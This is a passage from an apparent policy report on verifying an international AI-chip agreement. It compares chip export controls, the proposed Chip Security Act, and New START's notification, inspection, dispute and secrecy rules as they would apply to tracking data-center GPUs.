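The rule also covers rented chips. Since 2009, the bureau had held that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

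If a data center takes on such a customer after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, has to get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to keep serving them.

This is close to the notice of large rentals proposed earlier, and it comes with a number. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

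1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than five years to do 10²⁶ operations. An agreement aimed at training runs of that size could set a much higher threshold and spare many ordinary customers. But it should count linked data centers together, as the rule does, because otherwise a customer could stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of 50 sites.

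Export law applies according to a company's nationality, wherever the company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that an exporter needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary even if the subsidiary is outside China. This approach suits a government trying to deny chips to a rival, but it is less suitable for counting chips, because somebody has to trace the ownership of every company, and a takeover could change a chip's nationality without the chip moving.

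Other duties apply at the time of sale. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) expanded reporting on chip factories' newer customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters that want to sell H200-class chips to China to certify, among other things, that there is sufficient supply. The bureau can learn from such statements who bought a chip, but they don't keep that information up to date.

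### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require monitoring of exported chips after the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's main provision, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose any of about four options, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination.

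Companies could also attest to where their chips are, or the chips could send signals that reveal their location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a future chip agreement, a regular inventory would resemble New START's six-month update, since it would list what was at each site on a given date. The strictest kind of signal, which a GPU would send when it came online, could record that event but not give advance notice of it. It would not cover chips in a warehouse.

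An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would let the Commerce Department require a report to the bureau when a security mechanism fails to confirm what it is supposed to. It also calls for flexibility in countries whose laws protect privacy or require companies to store data domestically. A chip agreement would face the same difficulty, because an operator might break local law by sending reports that a foreign owner's government demanded. If the host country is a member of the agreement, it can change its law to allow the reports.

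*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to put the act in the annual defense authorization bill, and that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, approved on December 3, 2026. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text. The article describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department may still choose between them after the bill becomes law.

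### Whether companies could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act and once designed chips as a physicist, disagrees. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The magazine published the interview on November 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster conceded that NVIDIA's staff never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

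This is one politician's account of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But the association also has an interest, since its members would have to pay for the tracking and might lose sales. Independent technical experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available, as Foster had said.

NVIDIA has since made the association's position harder to defend. On November 30, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can track processors for U.S. government audits. NVIDIA also plans to check sites in person (Udinmwen 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The company presumably thinks the software can work,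 since it is imposing it on its own customers.

"Untested" is still a reasonable description at the scale of a chip agreement. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the software covers about 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement. Those GPUs are less than 1 percent of the 12 million chips that may have existed in May.

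The dispute is mostly about electronic tracking. The House committee's version of the act requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and it would accept inventories. Companies count their stock regularly, and the daily lists proposed here would depend mainly on those counts and on technicians' records. The industry could reasonably complain about the cost of the lists, but it would have trouble arguing that they were impossible.

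### Chips that stay at home

American export rules would miss most of the changes a chip agreement needs to cover. If a company moves 10,000 chips from a warehouse in Ohio to a data center in Texas and turns them on, it exports nothing, so it owes the bureau no export report. The Chip Security Act wouldn't change this, because it covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. Even abroad, an operator can generally take a chip out of storage and install it for an existing customer without making a new transfer that it would have to report.

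The United States briefly had a broader policy. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports on very large computing clusters, including their locations and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and require that the license be checked before the chip could connect. If the law applied inside the United States, the government would know about each chip before it began operating. China would still not get this information unless the two governments agreed to exchange reports, and Beijing would have to collect the same information from Chinese companies.

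## Checking notifications and handling errors, disputes and silence

A notification gives the receiving government only the sender's claims. Under New START, each side could send inspectors to check some of these claims against the weapons themselves. Each side also used satellites to monitor what it could of the rest.

### What New START's inspectors could check

Each country could make up to ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. Type One inspections took place at the bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. Type Two inspections mostly covered places with non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities, and weapons that the owner had converted or eliminated. Sites that the owner had cleared of such weapons stayed in the database as formerly declared facilities, and inspectors could also visit these to check for uses the treaty prohibited.

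The host country got little warning of which site would be inspected. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an inspection team had to announce its arrival at least 32 hours ahead, but normally named the site only after landing. The hosts then had an hour to stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving the site, and 24 hours to bring the team there.

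At a missile base, the hosts gave inspectors a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, after the hosts had the chance to put a cover over each one. The inspectors could also look inside one silo that the hosts had declared empty and read the unique identifier of every spare missile at the base.

The written briefing had to describe the base as it stood when the hosts stopped movements. This closed a gap in the notification rules, because the hosts could not excuse a missile in the wrong place by saying the five-day deadline for reporting its move had not passed.

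Missile 4471, which left Silo 07 for repair in the earlier example, shows how this worked. The pandemic had stopped inspections by 2021, but in an ordinary year Russian inspectors could have visited the base in early June, looked into the empty silo and read the missile's identifier at the maintenance facility. In July they would have needed a Type Two inspection to find it at the repair facility.

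Inspectors saw only a small sample. If 5 percent of a country's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random inspections of one missile each would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one such missile. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) explains that inspecting every missile at a base would have severely disrupted the base's operations, and that both sides thought the risk of discovery was enough to deter cheating.

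### What one unlisted item proves

Counting weapons at one site at a time reveals little about a national total. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) gives the example of inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have only 50 and be moving them between sites.

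Fetter and Garwin proposed issuing one tag for each weapon the treaty allowed. Any weapon without a tag would then be illegal, so finding a single one would prove a violation, even if the inspectors did not know how many weapons the country had. In their example, a country hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area and has a 20 percent chance of finding any missile there. Four inspections a year would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years, however many legal missiles the country had.

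New START came close to this with its identifiers and database, although each country applied the identifiers to its own weapons. For chips, the identity that the manufacturer builds into each one could serve as the tag. Under the deadlines proposed earlier, the manufacturer would report each chip 48 hours before it left the factory. A new chip would be in the database before anyone could install it, so an operator with an unlisted chip couldn't blame a late notification.

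Older chips would need a registration period, because some owners may not know exactly what they have. The agreement would also have to say who may own unlisted chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so an unlisted chip would prove a violation in a declared data hall but not in a university office. Fetter and Garwin saw the same difficulty with troop limits, because a country could claim that an armed man without a tag was a policeman.

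The tag also has to be on the right part. A permanent tag on a tank's fender is little use, because a crew can unbolt the fender and put it on another tank. A label on a server case has the same weakness, since someone can replace the chips inside.

If owners won't let inspectors connect anything to their equipment, the Buddy Tag is a less intrusive option. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the idea, which Sandia National Laboratories proposed in the early 1990s. The tag stays separate from the weapon, and inspectors check at short notice that tags and weapons match. This could help inspectors count stored boards, but it wouldn't identify the chips on them.

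Tags can't reveal a hidden stockpile, but Fetter and Garwin argue that tags would make one expensive, because a cheater couldn't send untagged missiles to declared repair shops and would need secret ones. This argument is weaker for chips. If 8 percent of chips fail each year, a secret cluster would still have 92 percent of its chips working after a year without any repairs.

Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would ever be allowed to find the untagged weapon. A cheating government would do better to delay or refuse the visit, and the world might then accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating. For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right. Governments could also presume that a state that refuses has something to hide, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

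### Reconciling the records

Inspectors can check a site's notifications against each other with a simple sum:

opening stock + arrivals − departures = closing stock.

Suppose a data center reports these figures for the first three months of a year, and inspectors count its chips on March 31.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 20,000 |
| Arrivals | + 6,000 |
| Departures to Site B | − 2,000 |
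| Departures to a repair center | − 500 |
| Expected closing stock | 23,500 |
| Inspectors' count | 23,260 |
| Missing | 240 |

The 240 missing chips would fill exactly 30 eight-chip servers, which suggests an unrecorded shipment. The inspectors would therefore check what the other sites received. If Site B has confirmed 2,240 arrivals instead of 2,000, a crew probably loaded 30 extra servers and nobody updated the list. The company can then balance both sites' records by correcting one entry. If Site B received 2,000 and the repair center 500, the company has lost track of 240 chips and has to find them.

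A site's total can be correct even when some chips have changed status without being reported. Suppose the same site began with 12,000 live chips, reported connecting 5,000 and reported removing 700. It should have 16,300 live chips. If inspectors find 17,500 in powered racks and the site's overall total is correct, then 1,200 chips that the database lists as stored are live. Inspectors should therefore do the sum separately for each status.

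Inspectors also need chip identifiers, so that an owner can't replace 240 missing chips with 240 others. Before they start counting, they need a briefing like New START's that covers the changes the operator has not yet had to report. Otherwise they would spend much of the visit investigating discrepancies that the next week's notifications would explain.

### How many entries to check

Inspectors could not examine every chip a large company owns. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, thought it would be extremely difficult for human inspectors alone to monitor a planned limit on more than 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 countries. The company in the earlier example has seven times that many chips.

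Fortunately, a random sample can be quite small. If a fraction f of entries is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 1 percent of entries false and 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The size of the fleet makes almost no difference, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of entries that are false | False entries among a million chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
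|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 |

Governments would have to decide how much cheating they need to catch. Ten thousand falsely listed chips, at 2.3 H100-equivalents each, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about two months, so looking for them with 300 checks several times a year would be worthwhile. A hundred such chips would take almost 18 years to finish the same run, and looking for them with 30,000 checks would waste inspectors' time.

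These odds apply only if the inspectors draw entries at random from the whole database. A cheater would probably keep its false entries together. If they were all at one of 20 sites and the inspectors visited five sites at random, there would be a 75 percent chance of missing that site, however many chips they examined. Spreading 300 checks over all 20 sites would mean about 15 at each, which inspectors could easily finish in a day, but it would require a lot of travel.

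Sampling declared sites doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors could check all million entries, find every chip in its place, and still miss 50,000 chips in a building that the company never listed. To find those, they need evidence that doesn't come from the owner.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word

The main sources of such evidence confirm quite different things.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it misses |
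|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales records | How many chips a buyer received | Where chips went after a resale |
| Makers' repair records | That a particular chip came back for repair | Repairs at the owner's own center |
| Power use | Roughly how much hardware is running | Which chips are running; stored chips |
| Satellite images | That a large site exists, and its approximate capacity | What is in the racks |
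| Electronic identity check | That a particular chip is genuine and running | Stored chips; the chip's location |
| Electronic location check | That a running chip is within some distance of a known place | Chips in transit or in a warehouse |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially anything, including a secret site | Whatever the staff don't know or won't tell |

Makers' sales records are the best place to start looking for hidden chips. The number of chips makers have shipped, minus the number owners have destroyed, should match the number in the database. If the database is 50,000 chips short, inspectors know that those chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Like makers' other reports, this total is less reliable when the maker and the suspected cheater are in the same country.

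Power readings could reveal unreported chips at a known site. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the site's other equipment. A hall with 10,000 live Rubin GPUs should therefore use no more than about 25 megawatts. If it steadily used 60, the extra 35 megawatts would be enough to run another 14,000 GPUs. Low power use is much weaker evidence of how many chips are present, because some might be idle. More precise conclusions would require predicting how much power a given job should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

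A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. A chip that answers in four thousandths of a second must be within 600 kilometers of the server, since the signal must travel both ways. This may be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. A reply from a chip that the database lists as stored would show that the entry was wrong.

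*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends using these delay measurements as a cheap first check and following up anything odd with a video call or a visit. Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to fake, and inspectors may have to consider whether the footage is AI-generated. Avellar wrote the guide for American export controls but expects the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

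Baker and colleagues think that checks built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they expect that such checks can be circumvented until researchers solve several hard security problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. Their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are, so these methods would probably work better against a large data center than a small one.

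None of this evidence covers stored chips well, so inspectors in warehouses would still have to check most labels by hand.

### Corrections and the consultative commission

New START's query and correction messages dealt with small problems in notifications. During an inspection, the inspectors could ask their escorts to explain anything unclear. If that didn't settle the matter, they could require the hosts to photograph the object or building. Both sides signed a factual report, to which the inspectors could add their doubts and the hosts their explanations.

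The two governments took harder questions to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a confidential forum that normally met at least twice a year and whenever either side asked. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, calls it "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The commission could also change technical rules without amending the treaty. For instance, it extended the period for discussing the exchange of missile-test data from the first 65 days of each year to the first 120. A chip agreement would need a similar body, because new hardware would keep making its forms and definitions out of date.

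The commission never fully settled the treaty's longest dispute, which was over weapons that the United States said it had converted. The United States had altered four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, 56 tubes in all, and 41 B-52H bombers, and it stopped counting them toward the limits. Russia complained that it "could not confirm" that the work had made them incapable of using nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States was declaring exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, and counting these 97 would have raised its total to 897.

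Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018) largely took Russia's side on the tubes. It argued that they should still count as non-deployed launchers unless the United States did something like fill them with concrete, because a crew could make a tube usable again by unbolting a cover and replacing the gas generator. The US government answered that it had exhibited the converted weapons and that Russia was free to examine them (Bugos, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, 2023).

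The treaty's wording favored the United States. A converted tube had to be incapable of launching a missile, but the American commentary allowed an owner to convert it back and declare it again. Russia's worry was still reasonable, because in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for conversion work to be done on the submarines after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists expects, however, that reopening the tubes would take several months and possibly years.

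By June 2023, the two governments had worked out extra procedures to address Russia's concern about the tubes, but Russia had already suspended its participation, and the bombers remained in dispute. The two sides disagreed about how hard a conversion should be to undo. Better notifications would not have helped, because both sides knew which weapons the United States had altered. A chip agreement should set that standard before anyone converts a chip, for example by requiring that reversing a conversion cost more than a new chip.

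### Telling a clerical error from a violation

Chip notifications would contain many honest mistakes. If one in a thousand of the million-chip company's 1.7 million yearly events had an error, the company would file about 1,700 wrong entries a year, or nearly five a day. It would be unreasonable to treat each one as a violation, but dangerous to ignore them. Fetter and Garwin warn that frequent false alarms make cheating easier to hide, and a country might cause them deliberately.

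Proving that someone lied is difficult, so the rules should depend as little as possible on intent. They could instead be based on whether the error hid working capacity and whether the physical evidence supports the correction. The rules below are suggestions.

| What inspectors find | What the operator must do | When it is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped identifier, with the chip in its place | Correct it within five days | If such errors exceed an agreed rate |
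| A chip at the wrong declared site | Correct the entry and show shipping records | If the records don't support the explanation |
| A chip listed as stored or under repair that is live | Disconnect it and open the whole hall to inspection | Immediately, above a small allowance |
| An unlisted chip in a declared hall | Show where it came from | Immediately, unless the maker failed to report it |
| A locked door | Open it within 24 hours | When the 24 hours are up |

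When inspectors check a sample of entries, they should also count typing errors separately from entries that give the wrong place or status. If 1 percent of entries contained typing errors, inspectors who checked 300 would nearly always find at least one, and they would learn nothing about cheating from it.

The direction of the errors is also a useful clue. A careless clerk should sometimes report too many live chips and sometimes too few. If both errors were equally likely, 17 or more out of 20 would be undercounts only about once in 800 times. A result that lopsided should lead to an inspection but not an accusation, because people may forget to report an installation more often than they report one twice.

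Governments would also need time limits for disputes. An operator might have five days to answer a query and the national authority another ten, after which the matter would go to the commission. Chips should count as live while their status is in dispute. Companies would then gain nothing by prolonging a dispute, and honest ones would want to settle it quickly.

### How the exchange broke down in 2023

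New START's means of checking notifications failed before the notifications stopped. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to let them resume, and that November it called off a meeting of the consultative commission at the last minute. Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending its participation, which the treaty had no provision for. Russia stopped sending notifications on February 28.

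The United States responded in stages. It proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, which Russia rejected. It then withheld its six-monthly data, and from June 1 it withheld notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as reversible and says the United States would undo them if Russia returned to compliance, which Russia did not do.

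American officials could still watch Russia's forces by satellite. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* found with high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads, and said Russia may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year.

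The last Russian figures, from September 2022, help explain why the warhead limit was the problem.

| Limit | Russia's last declaration | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 540 | 160 |
| 800 launchers and bombers | 759 | 41 |
| 1,550 warheads | 1,549 | 1 |

The Deep Cuts Commission judged that satellites alone should be enough to monitor the 800 limit with high confidence, and perhaps the 700 limit with somewhat less. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and easy to count, but warheads are hidden inside missiles, and Russia could have exceeded the warhead limit by adding two warheads.

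The missing notifications made Russia's warheads harder to count, because reports of missiles entering or leaving their launchers had helped American analysts keep their estimates current. The State Department conceded that resuming the exchange would not have removed all uncertainty, and it did not consider Russia's noncompliance a threat to American security. But after twelve years of regular data, the American government could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to one of the treaty's three main limits.

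### Whether satellites could replace chip notifications

If chip notifications stopped, satellites could provide some of the same reassurance. Large data centers are hard to hide during construction, so a government could be fairly confident that a rival had no secret site on the scale of Abilene. It would be much less confident that there were no small ones.

Satellite images would show far less about the chips inside a data center than about the building itself. New START banned concealment that would impede satellites, but it exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather. Data centers have roofs for ordinary reasons, and no treaty will make companies remove them. Like warheads, chips are hidden inside something that satellites can see, so a hall with 10,000 live chips may look the same from above as one with 20,000.

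Epoch AI's power estimates are uncertain enough to matter. If it estimated that a site had enough power for 330,000 Rubin GPUs, the site could have 132,000 more and still be within the estimate's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4. Those extra GPUs could finish a run of 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 30 hours. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger kinds of evidence, which seems right.

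A chip database would also go out of date much faster than New START's. Russia's arsenal changed little in a year, so its last declaration remained a useful guide. The world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months, so if notifications stopped and growth continued, about half of the computing power seven months later would be in chips that the last database didn't list.

A chip agreement should therefore help its members notice silence and respond to it quickly. Operators could send a daily list even when nothing had changed, so that a missing list would always mean a problem. The national authority would have 24 hours to explain it. After a week of silence, the other members could count all of that country's stored chips as live and demand an inspection. This would give the country a reason to resume reporting, and the week's delay would allow time to fix a fault such as a broken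 computer.

Governments could also protect the most important notices from wider political disputes. The United States and Russia kept exchanging missile-launch notices after the 2023 breakdown because a separate 1988 agreement required them. Governments could similarly sign a short, separate agreement that requires notice before very large clusters start operating. A state that left the main agreement might still prefer to send those few notices if its rival would otherwise assume the worst about every new data center.

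## What the notifications would reveal and how to limit it

Each New START notification reported one event, such as a missile leaving its silo, but the recipient could often infer more. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* explains that when a missile changed from deployed to non-deployed, the warheads on it changed status too. Satellites can't count warheads inside a missile, so American analysts used the notifications to follow Russia's warhead total between the six-monthly updates. The total fell slightly when Russia put a missile into storage, and by more when it unloaded a submarine's missiles before long-term maintenance.

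Suppose Russia's last update listed 40 missiles and 120 warheads at one base, an average of three per missile. If Russia then reported removing ten of the missiles, the United States could estimate that Russia had about 30 fewer deployed warheads, even though the removal notice gave no warhead count. The estimate would be wrong if those ten missiles carried more or fewer warheads than average, but an inspection of the base could improve it.

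Chip notifications would allow similar deductions, often about private companies.

### Reading one site's log

The log below is invented. It covers a site with two models of chip, and each of the newer chips is worth 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Date | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| March 1 | 40,000 older chips are live and 1,000 are stored |
| March 3–20 | 24,000 newer chips arrive from the maker and go into storage |
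| April 1 | 20,000 of the newer chips will go live in Hall 3 on April 8 |
| April 8–July 7 | Crews remove 400 newer chips and 500 older ones for repair, and install spares |
| July 10–25 | 30,000 more newer chips arrive, and crews install them in Hall 4, which has no power yet |

Hall 3 probably holds a single cluster of 20,000 chips, since they all went live on the same day. If the company used it to train a model, the run began on April 8 at the earliest. A competitor could also calculate the largest possible run. The hall has 50,000 H100-equivalents, so in the 90 days to July 7 it could have done at most 7.7 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶ at 40 percent of peak speed.

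The repairs give away how reliable each model is:

newer chips: 400 / 20,000 × 365 / 90 ≈ 8 percent a year

older chips: 500 / 40,000 × 365 / 90 ≈ 5 percent a year

The maker of the newer chip would not want its customers to see this comparison. It may be unfair, because new clusters tend to have more faults at first, but logs from several sites would show whether the higher fault rate lasted.

The log also shows the company's idle stock. Of the first 24,000 newer chips, 20,000 went into service and 400 replaced faulty ones, which leaves 3,600 in storage. At the current failure rate, those would last more than two years. Another government might reasonably ask why the company needs so many spares.

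Hall 4 would worry that government most. Electricians could connect its 30,000 chips within days, and the chips could then do 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. Preparation for a breakout would look like this, but a company waiting for its electricity supplier would send the same reports. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, New START required a country that thought its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as giving advance information about increased readiness. The chip operator could similarly explain why Hall 4 has no power and when it expects the connection.

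### What the log leaves out

Nobody could tell from this log which model the company was training, or on what data. Hall 3 might not be used for training at all, since the operator would not report what its live chips were doing or when a training run ended. A reader might try to guess how busy the chips were from how often they failed, but a bad batch would look much the same as heavy use.

The log doesn't identify the user either, unless the operator has rented out enough chips to trigger the rental notice proposed earlier. That notice would probably be the most commercially sensitive message in the system.

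Finding out what chips compute requires different tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how a cluster is used, but does not address undeclared chips. Governments have good reason to keep information about chip use separate from information about chip movements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that details of what chips compute could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

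### What satellite surveys already publish

Even without a treaty, outsiders can learn some of what the log would reveal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI sites. They measured the cooling equipment on four buildings and estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Vapor above a cooling tower and blurred colors around the fans suggested that equipment was running. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

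The survey estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips were in operation, together equal to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The range was wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Notifications would replace that range with an exact count and add stored chips, which the survey could not detect.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The entry *Google Omaha* lists four types of Google chip, 237 megawatts of computing power and a cost of $9 billion, and projects the site's growth to 2028. It marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that such surveys could also help governments check compliance with an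 agreement.

Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which a program looked for data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed every one below that. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-meter shipping container. A rival would therefore learn very little from the reported address of a huge data center, but may learn the location of a small one that it could not have found by itself.

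### Who would use the information

The treaty partner is supposed to draw conclusions from the notifications, and this usually helps both sides. If the partner knows that Hall 4 has no power, it doesn't have to assume that 30,000 chips are already running there.

If relations collapsed, the partner would be left with a list of targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff: a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that governments could accept the risk for data-center locations. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The argument is strong for large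 data centers, which satellites can find anyway.

A business rival would use the log to guess when a company's next model might appear and how fast the company was expanding, and the company would get nothing in return. New START's negotiators didn't have to worry much about commercial rivalry, but a government that received a foreign company's reports might be tempted to share them with its own companies. For example, American officials could pass Huawei's failure rates to NVIDIA.

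Thieves would learn more from the notifications than saboteurs would, since a saboteur could already find the largest clusters in public databases. Notifications about warehouses and shipments would be especially useful to thieves, because a truck is easier to rob than a data center. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s were worth about $31 million.

The public could use the figures to judge whether the agreement was working and whether their own government was describing it honestly, but rivals and thieves could read the same figures.

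### New START's secrecy rules

Under New START, each country could publish data about its own weapons, but it could publish what it had learned about the other country's weapons only if both agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The main exception was the three totals that counted toward the limits, which either country could publish for both. The treaty also barred the release of geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams without agreement in the commission.

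The public learned less under New START than under the 1991 treaty, when the United States gave anyone who asked a detailed list of both countries' weapons. Kristensen reports in *New START Data Exchange* that an American official told him everything in the new treaty's first exchange was classified. He warned that publishing less could create mistrust and make it harder to bring other nuclear states into arms control. The United States did later release some of its own data on request.

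Even the totals were informative. In the first set, Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, and 865 launchers and bombers altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* calculated from these totals that 344 launchers and bombers were not deployed, but left open whether Russia would destroy them or keep them in storage.

A chip agreement could adopt the same rules and let governments publish national totals of live and stored chips. But it would need to protect companies as well as countries. If a country had only one large operator, the national total would reveal that company's inventory. If it had two, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn how many the other had. Governments should publish a total only when it covers several companies of similar size, and promise not to pass foreign companies' data to their own companies.

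### Revealing less, and what it costs

Combining figures is the simplest way to reveal less. If the April 1 notice had said only that 20,000 more chips would go live somewhere in the country, rivals could not have linked them to a company, but inspectors would not have known which hall to visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a compromise in which sellers would record each transfer of a leading chip in a registry, while governments would share only limited, combined information about data centers. The registry would help trace chips after a sale but, like Shavit's directory of owners, would miss moves from a storeroom to a rack.

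Governments could also delay sensitive details, as New START did with its six-monthly warhead totals. A similar delay for repair figures would do little harm, because failed chips add no computing power. Delaying the notice for Hall 4 would be a serious mistake, because its chips could finish a forbidden run in 20 days. Publication of that notice could still wait six months, by which time it would be much less useful to a competitor trying to guess a launch date.

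Notifications could also give vague locations. New START allowed this for bombers visiting foreign countries and for submarines being overhauled, both of which are hard to hide from satellites. If an operator reported chips "in Texas," nobody could check the report. A better rule would require the address but let the operator withhold the hall and rack numbers until inspectors arrived. That would delay the inspectors by perhaps an hour, while a thief or saboteur would have to search the whole site.

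A neutral recipient could see everything and tell the members only what they needed to know. The joint technical body that Scher and colleagues propose would get a register of chip clusters within 120 days and at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, checked by both sides, that could analyze confidential data and release only the results. For example, it might report that a country was within its limit without giving its total.

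Keeping such a place from leaking could require new hardware or very strict security. One successful break-in could expose every member's data. The members also could not compare the reports with their own intelligence unless they handed that over too. If they were told only "within the limit", they would not learn about the 30,000 chips waiting in Hall 4.

### How to seal a declaration

Alternatively, a country can use cryptography to fix the contents of a declaration now and reveal them later, one piece at a time. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a system, designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites early in any negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would help the United States attack it if the talks failed.

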